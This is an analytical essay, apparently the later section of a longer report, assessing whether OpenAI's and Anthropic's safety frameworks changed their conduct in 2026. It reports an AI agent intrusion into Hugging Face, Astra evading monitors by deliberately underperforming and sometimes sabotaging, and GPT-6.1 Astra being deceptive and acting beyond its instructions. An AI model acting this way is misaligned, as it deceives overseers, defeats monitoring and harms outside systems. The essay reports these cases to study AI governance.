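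Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, on 7 August, it determined that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

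OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account of the wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

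| What OpenAI did | Reasons it gave | What its 2025 framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | Security controls while a "High" model is in development, but no halt |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The breach, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research | A halt for a Critical model, but not for others |
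| Kept its largest planned run on hold | The same, and the need for more evidence that its models were aligned | A halt only if the model had reached Critical |
| Put Astra under its strictest security and monitored all of the model's tool use | The Astra finding | Safeguards during the development of a Critical model |

The framework best explains how OpenAI treated Astra. OpenAI says it began requiring monitoring of all Astra's tool use once it had made the finding of 7 August, and the framework tied such a finding to safeguards during development. Astra had not been involved in the breach, so without a Critical threshold, staff would have had no agreed point at which to slow its development.

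The breach better explains the other steps. OpenAI had already stopped its riskiest research runs before it made the Astra finding, so the rule for Critical models can't have caused that decision. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, which the breach had shown to be inadequate. A company whose agents had just hacked another business would probably have done much of this without a framework, if only to avoid a second breach while officials and journalists were watching.

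OpenAI played down the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. That statement suits OpenAI, because a company looks better following a plan than reacting to an accident, but OpenAI names the breach first in its own post.

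OpenAI also stopped short of a literal halt. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing was running under the new controls, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its Critical standard, so whether OpenAI complied depends on when it finished doing so. OpenAI wrote that over several weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it didn't say when they were complete.

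### What the "Critical" rating required

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had some room to choose a lower rating. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, but experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some standard protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have cited that result to keep Astra at "High". It accepted the stricter "Critical" rating, although that rating also signals to customers that the model is very powerful.

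At this level, OpenAI had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development as well as after release. In the framework, severe harm means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

To meet this requirement, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the systems that ran it and made it pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely. It also paused workloads that didn't comply. For the public release, it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Four outside organizations tried to break the safeguards against misuse and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

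OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI warned that the public monitor might miss misbehavior or intervene too late, but its leaders still judged the safeguards sufficient. The 2025 framework had postponed setting the Critical standard, so it gave outsiders no figure, such as a maximum rate of missed attacks, to check that judgment against.

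OpenAI also had its own reasons to contain Astra. In one internal test, the model broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software modeled on the kinds OpenAI uses in its own systems, while the previous model broke into one. A company that learns this will want stronger isolation to protect its own systems, whether or not it has a framework.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives some evidence that the rating mattered. On 22 September the company released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it rated only "High", with the same safeguards it had used for the previous generation. But Astra was also more capable, and any sensible company would protect it more carefully whatever its rating.

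Two models with nearly equal abilities on either side of a threshold would make a much better test. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of hacking tests. If a model that solves 49% gets ordinary safeguards and one that solves 51% gets encryption and constant monitoring, the rule is probably the reason, because the difference in ability is too small to explain such different treatment.

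Outsiders can't work out how much the framework delayed Astra's release, if at all, because they have no planned date to compare it with. The model came out 27 days after the finding of 7 August, but Axios reported that the timing had been unclear even before then.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice at the end of September, when it cancelled the next version of the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than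 GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

These reasons don't match any of the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework covers deception only indirectly. If a model is "High" or "Critical" in one of those areas and also tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking as the version before it, so this clause could have been a reason to hold it back. OpenAI's statements to the press explaining the decision don't establish whether anyone used the clause.

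OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the same decision. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, particularly if they plan to leave it unsupervised. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers still had a leading model. It made the announcement in the same week that it signed the White House accord, when another safety failure would have been especially embarrassing.

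The case is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI, but weak evidence that the framework stopped this one. It also shows why public cases could understate how often frameworks affect decisions. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Developers may have shelved other models without outsiders knowing, and some of those models may have failed a framework's tests.

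### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

In February 2026 Anthropic compared the results of its Responsible Scaling Policy with its 2023 hopes for the policy. No other developer has published such a direct assessment.

| What Anthropic had hoped | Its verdict | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for a launch | Met | The safeguards exist, but only insiders know why the company built them |
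| Other companies would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | Largely met | The dates of the policies and the texts of the laws |
| Crossing a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded others to act | Mostly not met | Anthropic's published test results and other companies' responses |
| Governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company | Not met | Whether governments have acted |

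The third hope was that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could argue that other companies and governments should act too. This failed because the thresholds proved so ambiguous that Anthropic could often say only that it couldn't rule the danger out, which was a weak argument to offer them. The policy could therefore change what Anthropic did without giving others much reason to follow.

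Anthropic had an interest in reporting both the successes and the failures in this assessment. The successes reflect well on the company, and the failures helped justify the rewrite it was announcing, which dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic attributed the failures mostly to immature science and inactive governments rather than to its own decisions. Testimony is more convincing when it hurts the person giving it, so Drake Thomas's view that the old thresholds led Anthropic to work on the wrong things is more useful, although Thomas was defending the new policy at the time.

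Anthropic's list of successes doesn't include any model whose training or release was delayed by the policy. The company had good reason to mention any such delay, since critics were accusing it of abandoning the promise to pause. But companies keep some delays secret for commercial reasons, so the omission doesn't prove there were none.

The changes do include safeguards and better documents. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on its safeguards. It found that the report helped its staff understand the risks, and it made a regular practice of publishing risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's safety policy seems to have caused this change fairly directly, because the company wrote the original report to show that it had met its own standard.

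### How good the evidence is for each effect

There is fairly good evidence that frameworks have changed evaluation and disclosure. Astra's system card follows the categories in OpenAI's framework and reports tests that a company would have little commercial reason to run. One test used 322 questions about virus experiments. OpenAI set a warning level of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56%. OpenAI also obtained unpublished laboratory data on bat coronaviruses to test whether the model could predict which mammals' cells the viruses could enter.

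The pledge study offers similar evidence. It found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly tested their models for every type of risk that the White House listed. They were also the first two developers with frameworks, but they may have been the most interested in testing anyway. Government institutes were also asking for such tests, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. Evidence from 2023 to 2025 is therefore the most useful for isolating the effect of voluntary frameworks.

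There is moderate evidence that frameworks have led developers to add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on extra protections in 2025 under rules they had written in advance, and OpenAI did so again for Astra. The timing fits the rules well, but it is much less clear how many of the safeguards the companies would have built anyway to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers or protect their own systems. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it monitors by roughly 20%. A company would want a reason to take on that expense, but the breach explains OpenAI's decision as well as the framework does.

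There is only weak evidence that frameworks have changed whether or when developers train and release their models. The best evidence is the slowing of Astra, which came almost three years after Anthropic published the first framework. But an incident weeks earlier may have contributed to the slowdown, and nobody outside the developer knows the original schedule.

Defenders of the frameworks can fairly reply that the rules had few chances to delay a release in 2023 and 2024. Rules for dangerous models can't delay anything until a developer has built such a model, and in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. The lack of delays in those years is therefore uninformative. But this defense doesn't apply to the period since, in which several companies have treated their models as dangerous and released them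 with extra safeguards.

### Records that would measure the effect

Developers already have most of the information that researchers need. The most useful would be dated records of each decision to train or release a model, including the planned date, the reasons for any change and who objected. Staff would have to write these records when each decision is made, because once a delay is public, the company has a reason to credit its framework, as OpenAI may have done in August.

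Records of delays can also overstate a framework's effect. Suppose a framework requires a filter that takes 30 days longer than planned, and the launch slips by 30 days. If engineers were also fixing a serious bug that would have delayed the launch by 25 days anyway, the framework added only 5 days, or none if the bug would have caused a 30-day delay.

Researchers could also count how often company leaders overrule safety staff. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a model, testing it further or adding stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leaders make the final decision. If the group asked for more protection in 6 of 20 cases and the leaders agreed each time, even though this delayed launches, the process would be changing the company's decisions. If the group approved all 20 without changes, the framework might have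 made teams prepare better beforehand, or the group might be a formality. Drafts of the group's reports would help show which was true.

Whether a company changes its rules or its conduct first also matters. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework as its models approached the Critical level. If the new version requires the isolation and monitoring that engineers installed that summer, OpenAI would comply from the first day. The rule would then have an effect only if it later stopped the company from removing those protections to save money.

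Outside evaluators may soon be able to collect some of this evidence. In November OpenAI began "embedded assessments," in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and the publication of findings. They could also ask to see planned release dates and the advisory group's recommendations, and interview staff separately about why a launch date changed.

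Some of these records may first become public through California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which partly concerns whether the company followed its own internal policies. Emails and minutes from the summer of 2026 could become evidence, and they might show whether the people who slowed Astra cited the framework, the Hugging Face breach or newspaper coverage.
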